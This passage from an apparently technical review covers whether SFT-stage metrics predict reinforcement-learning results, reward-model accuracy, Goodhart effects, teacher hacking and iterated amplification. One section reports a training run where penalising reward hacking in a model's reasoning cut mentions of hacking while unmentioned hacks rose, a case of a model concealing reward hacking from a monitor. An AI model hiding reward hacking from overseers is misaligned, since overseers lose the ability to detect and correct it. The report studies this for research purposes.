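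A better SFT model often did not make a better final model, contrary to the usual assumption. Mistral's score before reinforcement learning kept rising for four epochs of SFT, but its final score stopped improving after two. For Llama, training on varied examples without repetition gave a score 5 points lower on one benchmark before reinforcement learning but about 6 points higher after it. Training on short solutions quickly raised the score before reinforcement learning, probably because they resemble what the model would have written already, but led to worse final results.

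Held-out loss helps because it can reveal over-training that pass@1 misses. As a model trains repeatedly on the same examples, it becomes more confident in their exact wording. Its loss on new solutions starts to rise, even though it may still solve more test problems. Models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues suggest first ruling out checkpoints that are worse on both score and loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64.

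However, the comparisons cover only 16 and 17 versions of Llama and 10 and 12 of Mistral. With 16 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 0.4 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.75, and 0.8 to 0.98 for one of 0.94. With 10 models, the ranges overlap much more. The 100 random divisions reuse the same models, so the errors in the table don't include this uncertainty. The correlations also leave out Qwen3, whose final scores were similar after most versions of SFT, regardless of how much its early score had improved.

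### What this means for the Diplomacy choice

The comparison of training settings supports the Diplomacy team's reasoning. All four architectures learned from the same games and predicted the same held-out games, so their accuracies could be compared. In a similar situation, Kang and colleagues found that fit to held-out examples predicted results after reinforcement learning better than performance before it did.

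This support is limited because Kang and colleagues measured loss rather than top-1 accuracy and never compared architectures. Their differences in loss came largely from how many times each model was trained on the same examples, whereas the Diplomacy differences came from how the network represented the board. A loss that can be used to detect over-training may not help in choosing between two well-trained architectures.

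Pass@64 also worked at least as well as loss for ranking models, and it still worked when the training data differed. If the final result depends mainly on whether the model can produce good actions in several attempts, accuracy matters only as far as it reflects this ability. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their coverage theorems. Pass@64 is harder to measure in Diplomacy because no program can check immediately whether a turn was good.

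Evidence from earlier in training also favours held-out loss. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares models by their validation loss in pretraining, the long first stage of training on large collections of text or other data. Lower loss strongly predicted higher pass@1 after reinforcement learning, and the relationship became more regular with more reinforcement learning. Loss predicted the score just before reinforcement learning less precisely. The Diplomacy team hoped for this pattern, in which a measure of prediction matters more for the final result than for immediate strength. But pretraining losses vary with a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on, and these differences are much larger than half a point of accuracy.

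In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints of a 1-billion-weight model. Checkpoints with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterwards. Since almost every score improves during pretraining, this shows that pass@k can distinguish weak models from strong ones, but not that it distinguishes between strong models better than pass@1 does.

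### When more imitation makes a worse start

Several studies in 2026 varied only the length of SFT and found that the later checkpoint scored better before reinforcement learning but worse after it. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a coding model, on 5,000 examples for between 1 and 5.8 epochs. They then trained each checkpoint for 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight. The table shows percentages averaged over three random seeds.

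| SFT epochs | Pass@1 before | Pass@10 before | Highest pass@10 during | Pass@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.1 | 66.3 | 80.6 | 59.7 |
| 1.9 | 16.3 | 66.0 | 75.0 | 64.3 |
| 2.9 | 15.9 | 65.5 | 67.1 | 59.4 |
| 3.8 | 17.3 | 67.5 | 60.8 | 56.6 |
| 5.8 | 18.7 | 70.0 | 48.1 | 55.3 |

Aphale and Liu emphasise the fall from 80.6% to 48.1% in the highest score during training. Those scores came from 20 answers per problem, while the scores before and after training came from 128. The last checkpoint's highest score during training is below its score afterwards, so the two evaluations are not directly comparable. In the evaluation after training, the last checkpoint scored only 4.4 points below the first, and the checkpoint from 1.9 epochs scored best. The last checkpoint did worst in both evaluations, but how much worse is uncertain.

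Selecting by either pass@1 or pass@10 would have meant choosing this last checkpoint. Pass@64 barely distinguished the five checkpoints, staying between 89.7% and 93.2% for all of them. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was a better guide. It fell from 0.227 at the first checkpoint to 0.120 at the last, and its correlation with the highest score during training was 0.69, compared with −0.75 for pass@1.

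The same recipe did no such damage to a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its checkpoints finished between 84.1% and 88.4% on pass@10, in the same order as before reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to the larger model's higher pass@1, which was at least 35%, so few groups lacked a useful signal. When pass@1 is 8.3%, a group of eight attempts has a 50% chance of providing no useful signal because all eight succeed or all eight fail. Qwen's last checkpoint fell well below 8.3% during training.

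In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 2 and 32 epochs of SFT on mathematics. The longer training raised pass@1 slightly, from 15.2% to 15.8%, but reduced entropy from 0.184 to 0.024 and pass@k from 30.5% to 27.0%. The model trained for 32 epochs then gained much less from reinforcement learning, so pass@k was a better predictor of that gain here than pass@1.

In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal in a 30-billion-parameter model that learned to run short programs while solving mathematics problems. They started reinforcement learning after 1, 8 and 16 epochs of SFT. The epoch-16 checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the epoch-8 checkpoint, but it collapsed during reinforcement learning, while the epoch-8 checkpoint trained successfully. The epoch-1 checkpoint also collapsed, because it had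 learned to run programs often but not to use them well. Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend using pass@k and answer length to decide when to stop SFT.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several epochs of SFT can be important when it is the last stage of training, while earlier checkpoints can be better when reinforcement learning follows. Validation loss may help in choosing when to stop. In *SignalReasoner* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve wireless engineering problems. Its training loss kept falling after its validation loss had stopped improving much, and the final checkpoint was a noticeably worse start for reinforcement learning than an earlier one.

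### When pass@k misleads as well

The evidence for pass@k is weaker when researchers change what models learn in SFT. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on logic puzzles with a range of SFT losses. For Qwen3-1.7B, the loss that gave the best scores before reinforcement learning gave the worst afterwards. Ranking models by pass@k with a large k did not always match their ranking after reinforcement learning either.

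The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the example solutions, which another model wrote, and the answers the trained model writes. A solution may begin with a step the trained model is likely to take and continue in a way it would almost never produce. Learning that first step then helps little, because the model will continue differently during reinforcement learning. The paper's method, PEAR, gives less weight to a token if the model is unlikely to write what follows it. On the puzzles, PEAR raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 after reinforcement learning from 13.1% with ordinary SFT to 38.3%.

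*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer example of pass@k failing. It compares ordinary SFT with three methods that give some tokens more weight than others. One of them, DFT, weights each token by the probability the model currently gives it, so the model learns most from tokens it already expects and comes to expect them even more. The other two, both versions of PriFT, avoid this feedback by taking their weights from a frozen copy of the model from before SFT. The "prob" version uses the frozen model's probability as the weight, and the "mass" version leaves out tokens that the frozen model ranked too low.

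The table gives percentages for Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks before and after reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Here pass@1 is the average over 16 answers.

| SFT method | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.2 | 42.7 | 55.0 | 70.2 |
| DFT | 36.4 | 39.6 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7 | 46.2 | 63.8 | 70.2 |
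| PriFT-mass | 39.2 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 67.6 |

Before reinforcement learning, DFT led ordinary SFT by 13 points on pass@1 and 2 on pass@16. Afterwards, it trailed by 3 points on pass@1 and 11 on pass@16. Choosing by either early score would have correctly picked PriFT-mass for the best final pass@1. But ordinary SFT started with the lowest pass@16 and ended tied for the highest. The best choice also depended on which final score mattered, since PriFT-mass came first on pass@1 but third on pass@16.

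On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT still had a higher pass@1 than ordinary SFT after reinforcement learning (35.2% versus 32.2%). Two results for four methods are too few to show how often such reversals happen. DFT also left models giving almost all the probability to a single next token in many places, which pass@16 may not reveal if a model still has one reliable way to solve each problem it can solve.

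Two models with nearly identical early scores can also develop differently. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) trained agents that type commands in a computer terminal and read the output. Ordinary SFT teaches such an agent to predict only the commands. The new method, ActObs, also teaches it to predict the output, which the finished agent never has to write.

| Model and test | Score | Commands only, before | ActObs, before | Commands only, after | ActObs, after |
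|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, terminal tasks | Pass@1 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| 4B, terminal tasks | Pass@16 | 16.9 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| 8B, terminal tasks | Pass@1 | 9.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| 8B, terminal tasks | Pass@16 | 24.7 | 22.5 | 23.6 | 27.0 |
| 4B, code editing | Pass@1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| 4B, code editing | Pass@4 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 20.4 | 25.3 |

In the code-editing test, the 4-billion-weight ActObs agent was behind on both scores before GRPO and well ahead afterwards. For the 8-billion-weight agent on terminal tasks, the ranking also reversed on pass@16 but not on pass@1. The standard errors are about 1 to 1.4 points for pass@16 and less than 1 for pass@1. They account for chance variation in the agents' attempts but not for differences between training runs, so some smaller reversals may be noise.

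Neither score measured how well the two agents could predict terminal output. After SFT on commands alone, a model predicted it worse than before. ActObs preserved that ability, and the ActObs agent kept its commands more varied during reinforcement learning. Adding randomness to the other agent's choices to match the ActObs agent's entropy did not close the gap. Held-out loss on commands alone would also have missed the decline in prediction, because it doesn't cover terminal output.

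### When no sampled answer is correct

If a model never solves a problem, its pass@k is zero at every k tested. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) examines what reinforcement learning can do from that starting point. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Each problem requires two to four operations and includes both kinds. Qu gave three small models different amounts of practice with the separate operations and with combinations, which produced 18 checkpoints.

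Nine of the checkpoints solved none of the 150 held-out problems in 64 attempts each, and eight of those still solved none after GRPO. All nine checkpoints that had some success before GRPO improved. Two models could carry out each operation perfectly by itself but did not learn to combine them. After one of those models was trained on 100 examples of combined operations, its pass@1 was 6.4%, and GRPO raised it to 45.2%.

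Pass@64 better predicted the result of reinforcement learning than pass@1 did for one pair of Qwen2.5-1.5B checkpoints. The first checkpoint had a pass@1 of 0.5% and a pass@64 of 9.3%, while the second had 4.6% and 7.3%. After reinforcement learning, the first had the higher pass@1, at 39.9% against 31.1%. However, their initial pass@64 scores differed by only three problems.

The exception among the nine was a Gemma model, whose pass@1 rose from zero to 47.6%. It had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those successes were enough for it to start learning. A team should therefore measure pass@k on the reinforcement learning problems as well as on the final test.

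A nonzero chance of success is not always enough for reinforcement learning to improve a behaviour. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a model to question simulated patients before choosing a treatment. Reinforcement learning did not reliably restore behaviour for rare, dangerous cases that the SFT examples had covered poorly, even when the model could still sample the missing action. Average reward and average pass@k both give little weight to rare cases.

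Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@64, so the score beforehand is not a strict limit on what the model can learn. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), an agent trained with reinforcement learning solved 81% of the hardest group of tasks within 64 attempts, while the original model solved 77% and the SFT model 73%. The agent's pass@1 was 33.5%, slightly below the original model's 36.3%.

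A team that can run some reinforcement learning can also use the results to make predictions. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) studies mathematics problems that a model solves in at most about a tenth of its attempts, and tries to predict which ones it will get better at solving. Independent training runs tended to produce gains on the same problems. Checkpoints from existing runs predicted these gains better than signals available before reinforcement learning, including the probability the model assigned to a correct solution written by a larger model. Kang and colleagues similarly suggest running reinforcement learning on a few candidates first and using the results to predict how the rest will perform.

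### Collapse and the training method

A poor result after reinforcement learning may come from the training method rather than the starting model. Teams usually generate answers with one program and compute the weight updates with another, and small numerical differences give the same token slightly different probabilities in each. An error of 0.1 percentage points hardly matters for a token with a probability of 50%, but it doubles the probability of a token that had 0.1%. The update depends on ratios of probabilities, so a model that often writes very improbable tokens can make training unstable. In the tool-use experiment, the mismatch between sampling and training was about five times as large for the epoch-16 checkpoint as for the epoch-8 one.

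Cheng and colleagues suspect that the later checkpoint had begun to copy accidental features of its teacher's solutions, which made such tokens more common. Reinforcement learning also collapsed when the team made four updates from each batch of answers, but became stable when they made one update before sampling new ones. A checkpoint that fails with some training settings might therefore succeed with others.

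Lost variety and numerical trouble can be hard to tell apart. Aphale and Liu attribute the collapse of their last checkpoint to low entropy, which led to groups with identical rewards and therefore no training signal. But the checkpoint began with a pass@1 of 18.7%, when only about a fifth of groups would have had no signal, so the lack of signal better explains why it didn't recover than why it collapsed. Low entropy also can't explain the collapse of a version they trained to have artificially higher entropy. That version had a pass@1 of 60% before reinforcement learning, but its pass@10 never exceeded 21.4% in the evaluations during training, so it must have lost most of its ability almost immediately.

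Liu and colleagues also found that the computed updates to their model with 32 epochs of SFT were unusually large, yet its weights moved less and its score improved less. Averaging its weights with those of the pre-SFT model, and resetting the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence, restored much of the lost improvement. A good selection rule is therefore less important if a team can easily repair an over-trained checkpoint.

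Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and from models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Nearly all of it uses GRPO or a close variant. The type of task, model size and algorithm could each affect which early score predicts best. Only Kang and colleagues directly compared held-out loss after SFT with pass@1 and pass@k as predictors.

The Diplomacy loop should avoid some of GRPO's problems. Its operator selects the candidate move with the highest estimated value, so the network has a move to imitate even if every candidate will probably lose. The network learns that move by ordinary supervised training, which does not depend on ratios between two programs' probabilities. An overconfident network would still be a problem, because the 16 candidates it generates would be nearly identical.

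## What happens when training optimises a proxy round after round?

The Diplomacy team used imitation accuracy once, to choose between four architectures they had already trained. Training against a score adjusts the weights thousands of times, always in a direction meant to improve the score, so it can produce ways of scoring well that a choice between four networks would never reveal.

Goodhart's law describes the usual result: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is the best-known wording, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law later. The economist Charles Goodhart had observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control.

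### The highest of many noisy scores

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) calls the "regressional" form of Goodhart's law the most fundamental and unavoidable. It arises when a score is the sum of true quality and independent noise. Suppose the true strengths of game-playing networks have a standard deviation of 30 Elo, and a test measures each strength with a random error of 40 Elo. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(30² + 40²) = 50 Elo. Because high scores are partly luck, on average only 30²/50² = 36% of a network's apparent lead over the mean is real.

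Both columns of the table show how many Elo points, on average, a team gains over a typical candidate by keeping the network with the highest score.

| Candidates compared | Winner's lead in score | Winner's lead in true strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 10 |
| 4 | 51 | 19 |
| 16 | 88 | 32 |
| 100 | 125 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 162 | 58 |

The score overstates the winner's strength by 18 Elo with two candidates and by 104 with 1,000. But the winner among 1,000 is stronger than the winner among four, so in this simple model, searching more candidates never leads to a weaker winner.

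A wider search does harm when it reaches candidates whose quality no longer rises with their score. If the Diplomacy team had evolved thousands of networks, selecting for accuracy, each generation would have predicted abandoned games a little better. Eventually, the tendency to hold every unit might have lost more games than the other gains in accuracy won.

### Choosing a reward model by accuracy

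Reward models are the closest parallel in language-model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Teams usually compare reward models by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that a model ranks as people did. Like the Diplomacy team, they choose a component by how well it predicts human choices and then build further training on it.

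Wen and colleagues tested how well this accuracy predicts the final result. Because people's true preferences can't be observed directly, they used reward models in their place. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B on preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy and how much of the possible improvement a language model achieved when it optimised the proxy instead of the true reward.

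More accurate proxies usually gave better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 when the language model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 when it trained with PPO, a policy-gradient method. But proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

Part of the problem was which pairs the test contained. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n selection on pairs of a middling answer and a poor one, whereas for PPO it was most informative on pairs of a strong answer and a middling one. This is probably because a heavily trained model writes mostly strong answers, and the reward model has to tell those apart. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two also raised the correlations slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.68, although the margins of error overlap.

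If independent noise were the only problem, accuracy would determine how much of an apparent gain is real. With normally distributed quality and noise, whose standard deviations are σ_q and σ_z,

accuracy = 1 − arctan(σ_z/σ_q)/π,

real share of the gain = σ_q²/(σ_q² + σ_z²).

In the Elo example, accuracy on pairs is 70% and the real share is 36%. The real share rises to 65% at 80% accuracy and to 90% at 90% accuracy. Some of the proxies that Wen and colleagues tested did not fit this curve. When one reward model served as the truth, true quality hardly fell as the search for high rewards intensified. With another, it fell for almost every proxy, including some with similar accuracy, and noise alone cannot explain those falls.

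Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones. They trained three small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions, using reward models saved at different stages of training. The evidence is thin. All of it comes from one dataset with 3,853 training questions, and other reward models scored the finished language models. These scoring models were 70% to 78% accurate, barely better than the best reward models under test, so their errors may have affected the ranking.

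### Accurate rewards that hardly differ

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains more clearly why accuracy can mislead. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, but policy-gradient training also depends on how much their rewards differ. It raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average for the answers that the model being trained currently writes.

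In this invented example, a language model can give five answers, and two reward models score them.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fair | 30% | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Weak | 30% | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| Poor | 30% | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Gibberish | Almost 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A ranks all ten pairs correctly and B only seven, but training with B at first pushes the model towards the very good answer 40 times as strongly. That answer's reward is 0.72 above the average of 0.28 under B, but only 0.018 above the average of 0.982 under A. Both reward models use the full range from 0 to 1, but almost all of A's range separates gibberish from everything else, and the language model never writes gibberish.

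Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the rewards over answers sampled from the current policy. It is about 0.0001 for A and 0.064 for B. They proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3),

where V is the average reward variance at the start. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the one used in training. When the variance is low, the gradient (the direction and size of the update) is small, and so are the higher derivatives that could make it grow quickly, so the model stays close to where it began.

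For a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, they also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can make it fast. Which of two reward models works better can depend on the starting policy, because a reward model may give distinct rewards to one policy's answers and nearly equal rewards to another's.

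In the main experiment, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model, and used the scores of a separate, high-quality reward model as the true rewards. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from elsewhere. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the true rewards without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers (%) | Accuracy on other answers (%) |
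|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6 | 73.2 |
| Trained on 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained on 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6 | 75.4 |
| Trained on 0% own answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Truth with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |
| Truth | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |

The perfectly accurate reward model with smaller differences between its rewards improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, one proxy worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only a handful of reward models, and including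 the artificial one makes accuracy look worse.

Accuracy becomes more important the longer training continues. With an inaccurate proxy, the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the reward from the model with the highest variance rose most, but that model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise as much. Which of the four was best also depended on the language model.

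This kind of slow learning should not affect the Diplomacy operator. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection, which uses only the ranking. If the very good answer is among the samples, a best-of-16 operator picks it whether it leads by 0.01 or 0.70. A small lead matters only because errors in the value estimates can reverse it.

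### Repeating the whole process

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the language model's answers grow less like the ones people judged. In iterated RLHF, a team therefore collects new judgements after each round, retrains the reward model and optimises again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that over-optimisation tended to decrease over the rounds as the reward models matched true preferences more closely, although the gains became smaller.

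The weights at the start of each round mattered too. Restarting from the original model each time was robust but limited how flexibly later rounds could optimise. Models started in other ways often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. The basic form of expert iteration has a similar safeguard because it restarts its network from scratch each round.

Repeated training can also hide a fault that a team is trying to remove. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in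 the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A team that counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the fall in mentions.

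### Teacher hacking

Imitation can be a proxy that training optimises too far. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, much as the network in an improvement loop learns to imitate the operator. The teacher only approximates what the team wants, so imitating it more closely does not always make the student better.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, built an experiment in which they could measure both the proxy and the goal. An oracle model with 3 billion parameters defined the right behaviour. A smaller teacher and a still smaller student first learned from a limited set of the oracle's answers. The student then learned from the teacher alone, by matching the teacher's probabilities for each next token. On held-out prompts, the researchers measured the student's distance from the teacher (the proxy)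 and from the oracle (the goal). They define teacher hacking as training during which the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the oracle.

In one experiment, the student summarised news articles and trained for 50 epochs on a fixed set of 200,000 teacher answers. Its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose, even as its distance from the teacher kept falling. Ordinary overfitting would have made the student worse at imitating the teacher on new prompts. Here the held-out imitation score was still improving, so a team relying on it would have continued training.

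When the researchers generated new answers for every epoch, the distance from the teacher followed a roughly straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. When they used a fixed set of answers, the distance departed from that line around the time teacher hacking appeared. This departure was the clearest warning sign, and a team without an oracle could look for it too.

Generating fresh answers during training prevented teacher hacking, whether the teacher or the student wrote them, and so did stopping after one to three epochs. If a team has to prepare its data in advance, a wider range of prompts and several answers per prompt both help. When Tiapkin and colleagues kept the number of answers the same but drew them from half or a fifth as many prompts, the training loss and the distance from the teacher hardly changed, but the student ended up further from the oracle. Two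 students can therefore have almost the same held-out imitation score and differ in quality.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, found a case where fresh data was not enough. Their students wrote new answers to mathematics problems throughout training, and the teacher supplied its probability for each token. The share of answers with repetitive loops rose from 16.8% to 48.4%, and one answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. After enough repetitions, the teacher also gave a high probability to the next one, so a student could reach near-perfect agreement with the teacher by repeating itself. Sixteen repetitions reduced the measured difference between student and teacher by a factor of 63. When the teacher generated the text itself, it continued the loop in 93% of tests. Long answers leave more room for such loops than summaries do, which may be why Tiapkin and colleagues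 did not run into the problem.

The Diplomacy network's habit of holding every unit reinforced itself in a similar way.

The student also learned little from tokens where it already agreed closely with the teacher. When Yu and colleagues trained only on the 60% of tokens where the two agreed most, average accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 6.9% to 7.2%. Training only on the 20% where they disagreed most raised it to 14.6%. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026) similarly reports that the method with the highest task success, 53.9%, agreed with the teacher least, 57.3% of the time, compared with 62.5% to 78.1% for the other methods. However, that method used about three times as much teacher output, so the comparison is not equal.

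Sometimes the teacher is wrong. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and found that, on some tasks, teachers gave the incorrect solution a higher likelihood more than half the time. Doubling a teacher's size reduced that share by only a few percentage points. *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained models to read text from page images and found that the ratio of useful to harmful corrections from a fixed teacher fell on pages the student already read well. An improvement loop has some protection against this because the operator builds on the latest network and usually improves with it.

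### Loops with no outcome score

Some proposed training loops have no equivalent of a board game's final result, which shows whether the players' choices worked. One is iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described in 2018 in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They intended it for tasks too complex for a person to demonstrate or judge directly.

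A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer in one step. In the next round, the person works with copies of the improved model and can handle harder questions. The person and the copies together serve as the improvement operator, as search does in expert iteration, but no external reward measures whether the final answers are right.

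A team running such a loop can still measure how often the model reproduces the operator's answers to held-out questions. This imitation accuracy is one of the few measures available, which is a reason to prefer whichever of two models imitates more accurately. But the operator's answers depend on the previous round's model, so errors can build up across rounds even when imitation accuracy is high in each one.

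Suppose each question splits into four simpler ones, one wrong part spoils the whole answer, and imitation adds a 1% error rate in every round. The model answers the simplest questions correctly 99% of the time. After one more round, it answers questions one level harder correctly 0.99 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 95% of the time. Accuracy falls to 81% and then 43% at the next two levels, while the fidelity score stays at 99%. If imitation adds an error rate of only 0.1%, accuracy at the last level is 92%, so a small gain in fidelity can greatly improve accuracy.

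This calculation is pessimistic, because a person may notice answers that contradict each other or check one answer in two ways. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the method on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, with a program in place of the person. The model learned to solve all five, at most modestly more slowly than when trained on correct answers. They could confirm this because the correct answers were easy to compute, which they would not be for the tasks the method is meant for.

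### How hard the Diplomacy loop pushes its proxies

The Diplomacy team optimised only lightly for imitation accuracy when they chose an architecture, because they compared just four. If all four had been equally accurate, luck in the choice of test games would have put the winner about 0.3 percentage points above the group's average, assuming the earlier standard error of 0.28 points. The actual winner was 1.8 points above the average on no-press orders, though its half-point lead over the runner-up could more easily be due to luck.

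In each round of the loop, the network minimises imitation loss, as a distilled student does. But each round also brings new games, the remedy that worked for Tiapkin and colleagues. The operator also chooses turns by their estimated results instead of by how predictable they are.

The operator optimises the value network's estimates more strongly. It picks the highest of 16 noisy estimates on every turn, so the chosen turn's estimate tends to be too high. If the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the estimates have an error of 0.04, the chosen turn looks 0.088 better than an average candidate but is only 0.032 better. The value network learns from game results, so when turns that only looked good lead to worse results than it predicted, the next round of training lowers its estimates. If it learned from its own predictions instead, the overestimates could grow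 from round to round.

That check covers only matches among the loop's own agents. When a game stops early, players are scored by their share of the supply centres instead of by a win or a loss. A turn that works against those agents can still fail against people or DipNet, and no amount of training on the loop's results would reveal that failure.
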